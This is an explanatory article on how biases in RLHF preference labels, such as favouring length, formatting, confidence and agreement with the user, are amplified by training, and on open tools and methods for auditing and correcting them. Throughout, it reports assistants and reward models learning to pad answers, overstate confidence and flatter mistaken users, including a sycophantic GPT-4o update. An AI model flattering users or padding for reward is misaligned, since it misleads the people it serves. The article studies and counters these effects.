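# Correcting Preference Data After an Audit Finds Annotator or Judge Bias

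## How a rater's habit becomes a model's habit

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn much of their manner from preference data, which is made up of comparisons between answers. A person or another AI model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and developers train the assistant on many thousands of these marks. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better.

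The labels also reflect things other than quality, because people and AI models tend to favour answers that are longer, more heavily formatted, more confident or more agreeable, sometimes regardless of whether they are right. A preference audit measures which properties of answers a set of labels rewards. Correcting preference data means changing the labels, or how developers collect and use them, after an audit finds that the labels reward the wrong properties.

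### Where the comparisons come from

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the preferred answer. Many pairs come from raters, people paid by a developer or its data vendor to compare answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces the screen that Anthropic gave its early raters. The rater chats with the model, receives two replies and marks a point on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Because the number of points is even, the rater can't mark a tie. Before training, the developer usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which answer was preferred.

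Users also supply comparisons. ChatGPT has at times shown users two replies side by side and asked which one they prefer, and the public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) relies on such votes. A thumbs-up button provides less information because it rates one answer without comparing it to another.

In many open datasets, an AI judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) labels pairs or scores answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines one such dataset, UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 graded four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers then pair the top-graded answer with one of the others. The "preferred" answer only needs a higher grade than the other, so both can be wrong.

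As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over a large dataset, but collecting more pairs doesn't remove a consistent bias. Human bias is low only by comparison. In roughly 50,000 votes by Arena users, Zhang and colleagues found lists in 39% of winning answers and 32% of losing ones, and the winners averaged 192 words against 160. Some of that gap may be deserved, since better models may also write longer answers and more lists.

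### From pairs to a trained model

The model that writes the answers is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. During training, the policy writes new answers that no rater has seen, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to score them in place of the raters. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

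The link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer 1 a score of 2.0 and answer 2 a score of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that a rater picks answer 1. Scores of 12.0 and 11.2 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual labels more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater picked answer 1 and 1.17 if the rater picked answer 2.

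The simplest of several ways to use the finished reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead trains the policy. The policy generates several answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, also trains the policy toward higher scores but requires an extra model to estimate the expected score. Both algorithms normally include a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from its starting model.

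Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the policy on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In place of a score it uses this quantity:

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

In DPO, the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the starting model's. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the policy near the starting model. Because DPO fits this reward to the preference labels, bias in the labels can reach the policy here as well, and the developer has no separate reward model to test for it.

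### One bias, followed through

Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model learns from the texts and the raters' choices, without their reasons, and length is easy to detect in any text. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the longer answer. So far the reward model has reproduced the raters' habit without amplifying it.

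Optimization produces the exaggeration. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting policy writes long and short answers equally often, and the two kinds differ only by that score gap of 0.41. With β at 1, the trained policy writes long answers 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose them. The share rises to 69% with β at 0.5 and to 98% with β at 0.1, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO. It rises because the objective rewards high scores rather than a match with the proportions in which raters preferred each kind.

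The other methods also inflate small gaps. Best-of-N depends only on rank. If answers differ only in length and half of them are long, best-of-4 returns a long answer 94% of the time, however small the bonus for length, because a short answer wins only when all four are short. GRPO has a similar effect because it divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 produce the same training signal as scores of 1, 1, 11 and 11. Real answers also differ in content, which dilutes all of these effects. Even so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content.

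*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in general, training increases a trait when the trait is associated with high reward among the answers the starting policy would write. The change is proportional to the covariance between the trait and the exponential of the scaled reward. It follows that training has little variation to act on if the starting policy almost never or almost always shows the trait. It also follows that under strong optimization a few answers with extreme scores can outweigh the average, so a reward model that looks fair on average may still move the policy in the wrong direction.

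The measurements match the arithmetic. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied a public Anthropic dataset of rated conversations in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (word fragments) and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. A small model they trained on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. The lower they set β, the longer the answers grew. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had earlier found the same pattern with PPO in *A Long Way to Go*, where answers to web questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

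Newer models still have this problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A variant that rescaled the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens, with chat scores as good or better, so most of the added text did not measurably improve performance on the benchmark. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score, even in reward models trained to avoid length bias.

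Zhang and colleagues planted formatting biases in preference data and traced their effect on reward models and then on policies. They first trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every answer containing a list. When it compared versions of an answer with and without a list, it scored the list version higher 51% of the time, close to chance. They then added pairs in which the answer with the list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, and the figure rose to 77.5%. Policies trained against reward models with planted biases used more lists and bold text. The effect was stronger under PPO and iterative DPO, in which the policy repeatedly generates new answers for the reward model to label, than under ordinary DPO. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more.

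### Four biases that recur

Length is the best documented of the four. For example, a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. One answer gives only the figure, and the other adds a paragraph on the history of the Celsius scale. The rater picks the second because it looks more thorough.

Two answers can differ in formatting but use nearly the same words. If a user asks whether to take an umbrella, one answer might be a plain sentence saying that rain is likely after three o'clock, while another spreads the same forecast over a heading, three bold bullet points and an emoji. In this example, the rater picks the formatted answer. Length and formatting are both style features, meaning properties of how an answer presents its content, and a short script can count them.

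Confidence is harder to measure. Suppose someone asks when a village church was built. One answer says the records disagree but point to the 1840s, and the other says 1843. A rater who can't check may well prefer the exact date, even if it is invented.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user might write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and ask for help with a school talk about it. One answer corrects the claim, while the other praises the idea and drafts the talk. The rater, who may also believe the claim, chooses the draft. An auditor cannot spot this bias from the answer alone, because it depends on how the answer relates to the user's belief. An earlier analysis of human preference data, which both *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) and Shapira and colleagues cite, found that raters were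 more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They took factual questions and added a user who suggests a wrong answer or disputes a reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Optimization therefore amplifies whichever kind of answer the reward model already scores higher. Because the model was told to write both kinds of answer, the percentage is weak evidence of how often deployed assistants flatter people. OpenAI's GPT-4o shows that they can, since it became extremely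 sycophantic after an update in April 2025.

### Where a developer can step in, and where a fix shows

A developer can intervene at several points in this chain. Before collecting labels, the developer can rewrite the instructions to raters, or change the rating scale so that raters grade accuracy separately from presentation. If an AI judge does the labelling, the developer can change its prompt, replace it or adjust its scores. The developer can also remove existing labels, give them less weight or reverse the preferences they record, and can add answer pairs in which the plainer or shorter answer is better. During evaluation, the developer can statistically adjust for the effect of style on the scores used to rank models.

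A correction at any of these points can show up at three levels, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The first is the labels or the leaderboard. Raters with new instructions might choose the longer answer 52% of the time instead of 60%, or the leaderboard's order might change, but no model's behavior has changed yet. The second is the reward model, which might now give equal scores to a long and a short version of the same answer. The third is the policy, where the evidence is a measured change in what a model writes after training, or in which answers best-of-N selects, when either uses the corrected data or reward.

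An experiment by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, shows why the third level needs its own test. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both side effects. Checking only length would have missed them. The experiment used one small model, so it cannot establish how common such side effects are.

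Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of stored answers cannot, in general, show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another trait, or overshot and made answers worse. This is true even if the tester knows the true quality of every stored answer, because a newly trained policy writes different answers, and the stored ones don't determine how the corrected reward will affect those. They surveyed 30 published mitigation methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out the last two outcomes.

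## Running an audit with open tools

A short script can count words and bullet points, but auditing confidence, politeness or agreement with the user requires reading the answers, and a dataset may hold tens of thousands of pairs. Researchers have published several tools that use a language model to read the answers. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these, an open-source toolkit that measures how strongly a set of preference labels favours each trait on a fixed list.

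### From pairs to a score

The input is an ordinary set of preference pairs. An AI annotator, a language model that labels traits instead of overall quality, compares the two answers in each pair. For every trait on the list, it picks the answer that shows the trait more, or labels the trait as present in both answers or not applicable. It isn't given the rater's choice. Comparing answers is easier than scoring them because a model can pick the friendlier of two answers without keeping a consistent scale of friendliness across thousands of answers.

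The standard list has 40 traits covering format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety, and reasoning. Examples are "is more verbose", "makes more confident statements" and "agrees with user even if factually incorrect". Developers can add their own. One request to the annotator covers many traits, which keeps audits cheap. Findeis and colleagues spent a little under $150 on all the new annotations for the latest version of their paper.

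The toolkit then compares the annotator's picks with the rater's preferences and calculates three numbers. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa, an old statistic for agreement between two labellers, measures how often the trait and the preference point to the same answer, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

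Strength, the toolkit's main score, is kappa times relevance and runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means raters tended to prefer answers with more of the trait, and a negative value means they tended to reject them.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and the annotator finds a difference in confidence in 4,000 of them, so relevance is 0.4. In 2,800 of those 4,000 pairs, the rater preferred the more confident answer, so agreement is 0.7. Chance agreement is 0.5, which makes kappa (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Strength is relevance times kappa, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This matches the more confident answer's net wins as a share of all pairs. It won 2,800 times and lost 1,200 times, and the difference of 1,600 is 16% of 10,000.

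Chance agreement is 0.5 because the toolkit shuffles the order in which the annotator sees the two answers. Standard statistics packages instead estimate chance agreement from how often each labeller picks the first or second position, and this estimate can be badly wrong. In MultiPref, a public dataset discussed below, 77% of the preference labels point to the answer stored second. The standard formula treats that imbalance as a habit of the raters and shrinks the strength for concision from −0.29 to −0.06. A developer who calculates kappa without the toolkit should randomize the stored order first.

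The toolkit randomly resamples the pairs 10,000 times and reports a 95% confidence interval for each score. It also runs a significance test, corrected for testing many traits at once.

### What the audits found

Findeis and colleagues audited 10,000 English Arena conversations that users voted on between June and August 2024. Structured formatting had the highest strength (0.17), followed by verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), and examples and confidence (0.10 each). Concision had a strength of −0.09, and admitting limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05.

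These numbers look small because strength reaches 1 only if the answers in every pair differ in a trait and the answer with more of it always wins. In terms of win rates, the more structured answer won about 62% of the pairs that differed in structure, and the more confident answer won about 62% of those that differed in confidence. The more verbose answer won about 58% of the pairs that differed in verbosity. As in the earlier worked example, strong optimization on even a 60% preference can make a model show the trait in nearly every answer.

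Multiplying kappa by relevance keeps rare traits from dominating the results. By kappa alone, offensiveness would be the trait Arena voters favoured most, at 0.74, although the two answers differed on it in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. But the weighting can also give a low rank to a rare trait that matters. Agreeing with a user who is factually wrong had a strength of 0.02 in Arena because the answers differed on it in only about 5% of pairs. Its kappa was 0.29, meaning the more sycophantic answer won about 65% of the time in those pairs. In MultiPref the kappa for this trait was −0.36, so raters tended to reject such answers. An auditor looking for sycophancy should read kappa and relevance separately rather than rely on the ranking by strength.

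MultiPref lets auditors compare different kinds of labeller on the same answers. Two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, acting as an AI judge, labelled each of its roughly 10,000 pairs of answers. Because many people shared the human labelling, Findeis and colleagues divided those labels into two expert sets and two non-expert sets, each covering every pair.

| Trait | Experts (two sets) | Other raters (two sets) | GPT-4-Turbo |
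|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All five sets favour the same traits. Experts chose the more verbose answer least often, in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-4-Turbo chose it most often, in about 70%. The confidence intervals for GPT-4-Turbo and the non-experts on verbosity overlap almost completely. GPT-4-Turbo stands out more clearly on bold text and structure.

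Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges and non-experts may follow simpler rules than experts do, but they did not test this. The same pattern could appear if AI judges and non-experts were just more consistent than experts. Random choices pull every score toward zero, so a judge that makes fewer of them will score higher on any trait it favours, even if its underlying preferences are the same.

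The results also depend on what people were talking about. PRISM is a dataset of about 8,000 conversations, many on controversial subjects such as abortion and religion. Its raters favoured politeness (strength 0.15), while Arena voters were indifferent to it (0.01). In the first version of the paper, Findeis and colleagues also split Arena votes by writing task. Verbosity scored 0.20 for songwriting and 0.16 for résumés and cover letters, but −0.03 for professional emails, where concision scored 0.10. A uniform length penalty would push email answers further toward the concision that voters already prefer.

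### How far the AI annotator agrees with people

All these scores depend on an AI annotator reading traits correctly. To check this, two of the paper's authors labelled ten traits in 101 random Arena pairs without seeing the AI's labels. For each trait, they decided whether it applied to the pair and, if it did, which answer showed it more.

The audits used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost Google model, as the AI annotator. Averaged over the ten traits, it agreed with the combined labels from two people 80% of the time on whether a trait applied and 88% of the time on which answer showed it more. The two people agreed with each other 82% and 88% of the time, so on average the model was about as close to them as they were to each other. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's agreement, because the combined labels treat a trait as not applicable whenever the two people picked opposite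 answers, which excludes the most disputed cases from the model's 88%.

Averages also hide large differences between traits. Agreement on which answer showed more of the trait was 95% for verbosity, 89% for structured formatting and 84% for confidence, but only 64% for factual correctness. Guessing would give 50%. The evidence that Arena voters reward factual correctness is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they reward length. Taking three votes from the annotator, and counting a trait only when all three agreed, raised agreement on factual correctness to 78% and average agreement to 95%, at three times the cost.

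Even human judgments are a shaky standard for confidence, because the two people agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time.

In a second test, Findeis and colleagues checked whether AI annotators favour models from their own company. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 each label nearly 5,000 pairs of responses, in which GPT-4o and one of ten models answered the same prompt. Strength scores measure how much more a model shows a trait than GPT-4o does. When both annotators found a significant difference, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. Switching annotators shifted the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models by only about 0.02 on average, relative to OpenAI's. On single traits, however, the shift between two companies' models was typically around 0.1 and reached 0.54.

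Changing the annotator reversed some individual results. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled GPT-5.1-Chat as less confident than GPT-4o, with a strength of −0.12, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled it as more confident, at 0.44. GPT-5.1-Chat comes from OpenAI, so neither annotator was judging a model from its own company. The two annotators seem to have applied different meanings of "confident". The test compared models rather than preference labels, but both calculations use the same kind of trait label. A developer who finds that a dataset rewards confidence should repeat the measurement with an annotator from another company.

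In November 2026, the toolkit's developers ran six AI annotators on the original 101 pairs. The six included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison. Each annotator labelled every pair twice, once with the answers in each order. A stricter set of labels keeps only the votes that were the same both times, to guard against a model that favours whichever answer comes first. Because the votes appear alongside the human labels, a developer can compare annotators trait by trait before paying for a full audit.

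Much of the labelling is already done for the public datasets Arena, MultiPref and PRISM. The trait labels from their audits are free to download as *Feedback Forensics Annotations*. The download leaves out most of the original text but includes identifiers for matching each label to its pair of responses.

### Letting the data propose the traits

An audit with a fixed list can find only what is on the list. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a way around this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers according to written principles, known as a constitution. The inverse problem is to start from the judgements and find a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original preference labels as possible.

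The method first shows a language model one pair at a time, with its label, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many of these principles are near-duplicates, so the algorithm groups similar ones and keeps one at random from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. Finally, the algorithm discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, which is strength before dividing by the number of pairs.

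The method needs little data. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues drew principles from 65 human-labelled pairs and tested them on 65 others. On the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with the raters about as often with the principles as without them. That result can't show whether the principles capture the raters' preferences, because GPT-4o's default choices already matched most of those preferences.

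The researchers then reversed every label and repeated the experiment. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels by default and 66% when given principles drawn from the reversed data. The principles clearly carried information about the labels, but a complete reversal is much easier to detect than the slight bias that most audits are meant to find.

The default 10% cutoff can also exclude less common biases. Agreement with mistaken users distinguished the two responses in about 5% of the Arena pairs, so the cutoff would probably remove a principle describing it.

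Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) take a more statistical route in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, usually shortened to WIMHF. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data into a few simpler parts, learns to describe these differences with 32 features. Only about four of them are active in a typical pair.
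2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model uses the description to label 300 other pairs. If its labels don't correlate with the feature, the researchers drop the feature.
3. A logistic regression, which uses the same function as the Bradley-Terry model, estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in word count stays constant.

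The first two steps don't use the preference labels, so a developer can run them before paying any raters. They show which preferences the dataset can measure. For example, if both answers in every pair use bullet points, the labels can't show whether raters like bullet points.

Movva and colleagues applied the procedure to seven datasets. In Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31. They later used the refusal feature to choose which labels to flip. Because the regression holds length constant, the formatting result can't be due simply to formatted answers being longer. *Feedback Forensics* measures each trait separately, without adjusting for length, so some of its score for structure may be due to length.

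Whether confidence helped an answer depended on the dataset. In Anthropic's dataset of rated conversations, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected lost 14 points. On Reddit, where upvotes serve as the labels, definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points. But in PRISM, answers that asserted a definite opinion instead of staying neutral lost 8 points. A developer who trains on a mixture of these datasets would combine opposite signals.

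### What each tool finds and misses

Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI. They took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets and counted how many significantly predicted the labels after controlling for length and the method's other features. WIMHF had 43 out of 50, and Inverse Constitutional AI had 28. When the same regression included both methods' features, the counts were 34 and 21.

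Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad statements, such as a preference for answers that address the request "with creativity and clarity". It missed both the formatting preference and the preference for unsafe answers in Arena. It did better than WIMHF on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features stayed significant in the joint regression, compared with four for WIMHF. The test somewhat favours WIMHF because WIMHF adjusts for length before choosing its leading features and Inverse Constitutional AI does not.

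For *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on expert and non-expert labels for 1,000 MultiPref pairs. The expert run produced the principle "provides more detailed explanations", and the non-expert run produced "provides more detailed information". Because each run words its principles differently, the results can't show which group cares more about detail. A fixed list of traits makes the groups comparable, because the annotator labels each trait once and the toolkit compares those labels with both sets of preferences. However, the run did reveal that the fixed list had no trait for level of detail.

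WIMHF's features explain only about two thirds of what a trained reward model can predict about the labels, and the rest remains undescribed. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, where an auditor could most easily check whether raters chose style over accuracy.

Sycophancy is particularly hard to detect with WIMHF, which embeds the answers but not the prompt because including the prompt didn't improve predictions. An answer that praises the user may still stand out by its tone, but one that calmly repeats the user's mistake looks like any other statement.

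### What a correlation cannot show

All three tools measure which traits correlate with winning, but a trait can correlate with winning without being the reason raters chose an answer. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, WIMHF found that answers emphasizing sustainability and eco-friendly options were 34 points less likely to win. The raters seem to have been rejecting irrelevant material rather than environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt, and 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Flipping those labels to remove an apparent political bias would have taught the model to go off topic.

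Traits also overlap. In the Arena audit, the AI annotator tended to label the same answers as more factually correct, more structured, more verbose and more confident. Better answers may have all four properties, or the annotator may mistake polish for accuracy. Researchers can't tell which is true from the preference labels. Adjusting for length, as WIMHF does, removes only one competing explanation. To isolate a cause, researchers need to compare answers that differ in only one property, as they do in counterfactual tests of reward models.

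The cause matters less for predicting what training will do because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that merely correlates with the labels. If every off-topic answer in a dataset mentions sustainability, a reward model may learn to penalize the subject even where it is relevant. The audit correctly identifies this risk, but it doesn't show which correction to make. It also covers only the labels, not the reward model or the policy.

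### Choosing a tool

Length and visible formatting are best measured with a script. In one of the tests for *Feedback Forensics*, the toolkit and another tool, VibeCheck, used the same AI model to measure ten traits on the same 1,000 MultiPref pairs. Their results agreed on the direction of eight traits but not on verbosity and concision, for which *Feedback Forensics* measured strengths of 0.23 and −0.25 and VibeCheck measured strengths near zero. Counting words would avoid that disagreement, and the count can be used as a control in a regression.

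*Feedback Forensics* is the best choice when a developer already has a list of suspected biases or wants to compare groups of raters, because its scores use the same scale across datasets. It can also compare two models' answers, as Findeis and colleagues did with two versions of Llama 4, so the same list of traits remains useful after training. WIMHF suits a large dataset whose problems are unknown, particularly if length might be masking other problems. Inverse Constitutional AI is better when there are only a few dozen or a few hundred labels, or when the developer wants written rules to edit and give to an AI judge.

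The tools also work well in sequence. A developer can use WIMHF or Inverse Constitutional AI to find candidate traits, add them to the *Feedback Forensics* list, and measure them on pairs not used in the search. Fresh pairs matter because a search through many possible traits will turn up some that fit the original data by chance. Findeis and colleagues also strongly recommend reading examples by hand, and their browser app shows the pairs behind each score.

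## Deciding which rewarded qualities are errors

An audit shows which qualities the labels reward, but not which ones they should reward. In the Arena audit, winning answers tended to be more factually correct and more verbose. A developer would want to keep the preference for correctness, but it is less clear whether the preference for verbosity is a mistake.

### Two explanations for a preference for length

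Raters who are short of time or can't check an answer's content may take its length as a sign of knowledge or effort. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) describes the result as a reward model that conflates verbosity with quality.

A longer answer may contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates an answer's desirability from its "information mass", or how much information it carries. If a user asks how to repot an orchid, advice on which soil to use and a paragraph on Victorian orchid collectors would both make the answer longer, but only the soil advice would help the user.

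Real ratings fit both explanations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers to the same prompt on a 100-point scale. Of twelve text features, length was the most strongly associated with ratings. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for which model wrote them. When people later compared two answers from the same model, the longer one had a smaller advantage of 1.8 points.

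Part of this preference for longer answers seems to be taste. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, which is hard to explain if people only use length as a shortcut for judging quality. Participants also perceived longer answers as more "factual and informative", but the survey combined those two qualities in one question, so we can't tell whether readers learned more or just found long answers more convincing. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, and an extra sentence is more likely to add something useful at that length than in a 1,000-word answer.

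### What happens when training removes the preference

If length sometimes carries useful information, removing all dependence on it could do harm. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested this on WebGPT, a public dataset of about 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. They trained four reward models from Vicuna-7B, a small open model:

- The standard model learned from the original pairs.
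- The balanced model learned from pairs selected so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference.
- ODIN, an existing method, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. Training pushes one head to track length and the other to ignore it, and the developer then discards the length head.
- ALBM, the researchers' own method, keeps both heads and adds a component that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count.

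A failure in the table below means that the reward model scored the rejected answer higher. The last column compares answers from a policy trained against each reward model with answers from the starting model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failures where raters chose the longer answer | Failures where raters chose the shorter answer | Change in policy's answer length |
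|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | +32% |
| Balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | −37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | +4% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | +15% |

Balancing and ODIN both removed most of the correlation with length, but they also lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points and more than doubled failures on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues conclude that some prompts need longer answers and that uniform corrections don't account for this. They contrast requests to "explain to me like I'm five", which invite detail, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which needs only a short answer.

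The failure rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer won, not by what the prompt called for. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would never fail on pairs the longer answer won and would always fail on the others. Any method that reduces dependence on length will therefore tend to raise the first failure rate and lower the second, whether or not the raters had good reasons for their choices.

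In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone, then train the reward model to produce scores that don't correlate with those predictions. They used Anthropic's dataset of rated conversations, where the longer answer won 58% of the test pairs, so a model that always chose the longer answer would be right 58% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 81% to 74% where the longer answer had won and rose from 57% to 66% where the shorter one had, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model lost a shortcut rather than the ability to judge answers, but they concede that people may really prefer some longer answers, especially when they ask for detail.

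Overall accuracy can't show whether a rewarded quality is an error if the test labels share the bias of the training labels. More careful labels make a better test. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese benchmark from the judgements of 29 professional annotators, who could look up facts and whose work went through several rounds of review. They trained reward models on a separate set of pairs labelled by GPT-4o, in which preferred answers averaged 458 characters and rejected ones 394. Balancing those pairs by length raised accuracy on the human benchmark from 77.8% to 79.0% for public prompts and from 74.3% to 76.8% for prompts from real users.

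Balancing therefore lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. The languages, models and datasets all differed, so the source of the test labels may not be the only reason for the difference. The loss also varied within Bu and colleagues' tests. Balancing and ODIN each lowered accuracy by more than six points on technical questions from Stack Exchange, but by almost nothing on Anthropic's conversations. ALBM's small gain over the standard model disappeared with two other base models.

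Comparing the trained policies' answers avoids the problem of biased test labels, but the result depends on the judge. Bu and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each debiased policy with the one trained on the standard reward model. The balanced policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, ODIN's policy won about as often as it lost, and ALBM's won 37% and lost 28%. Balancing probably shortened answers too much, since they were less than half as long as the standard policy's. But GPT-4o may favour longer answers, in which case the result exaggerates how much balancing reduced quality.

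The same objection doesn't apply to Zhao and colleagues' result. Their Qwen policy wrote 174 tokens on average when trained with DPO on labels from the debiased reward model, compared with 254 when the labels came from the standard one. Without any adjustment for length, GPT-4 preferred the shorter answers to the starting model's 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the longer answers. A judge bias towards long answers would have favoured the longer-writing policy, so much of the lost text was probably padding.

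A correction can also create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on grade-school math, using a wrong answer and two versions of a correct one, a short version averaging 171 words and a padded version averaging 477. Several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Such models can still score longer answers higher overall, so a positive correlation between score and length doesn't prove that a reward model needs a stronger length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also note that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content.

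### When the right answer depends on context

In the Chinese data, Wen and colleagues found that human annotators tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. GPT-4o also favoured longer answers at moderate differences. These tendencies were weak, but they suggest that a fixed penalty per word is the wrong correction, because it treats a useful extra sentence the same as one that pads an already long answer.

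Whether a rewarded quality is an error also depends on the task. Arena voters favoured verbosity in songwriting and concision in professional emails, and Findeis and colleagues found similar splits for other traits. Formal language had a strength of 0.14 for résumés and cover letters but −0.08 for emails. Structured formatting scored 0.22 for résumés and only 0.03 for emails. A developer who saw only the average across tasks might penalise headings even in résumés, where they help readers find information.

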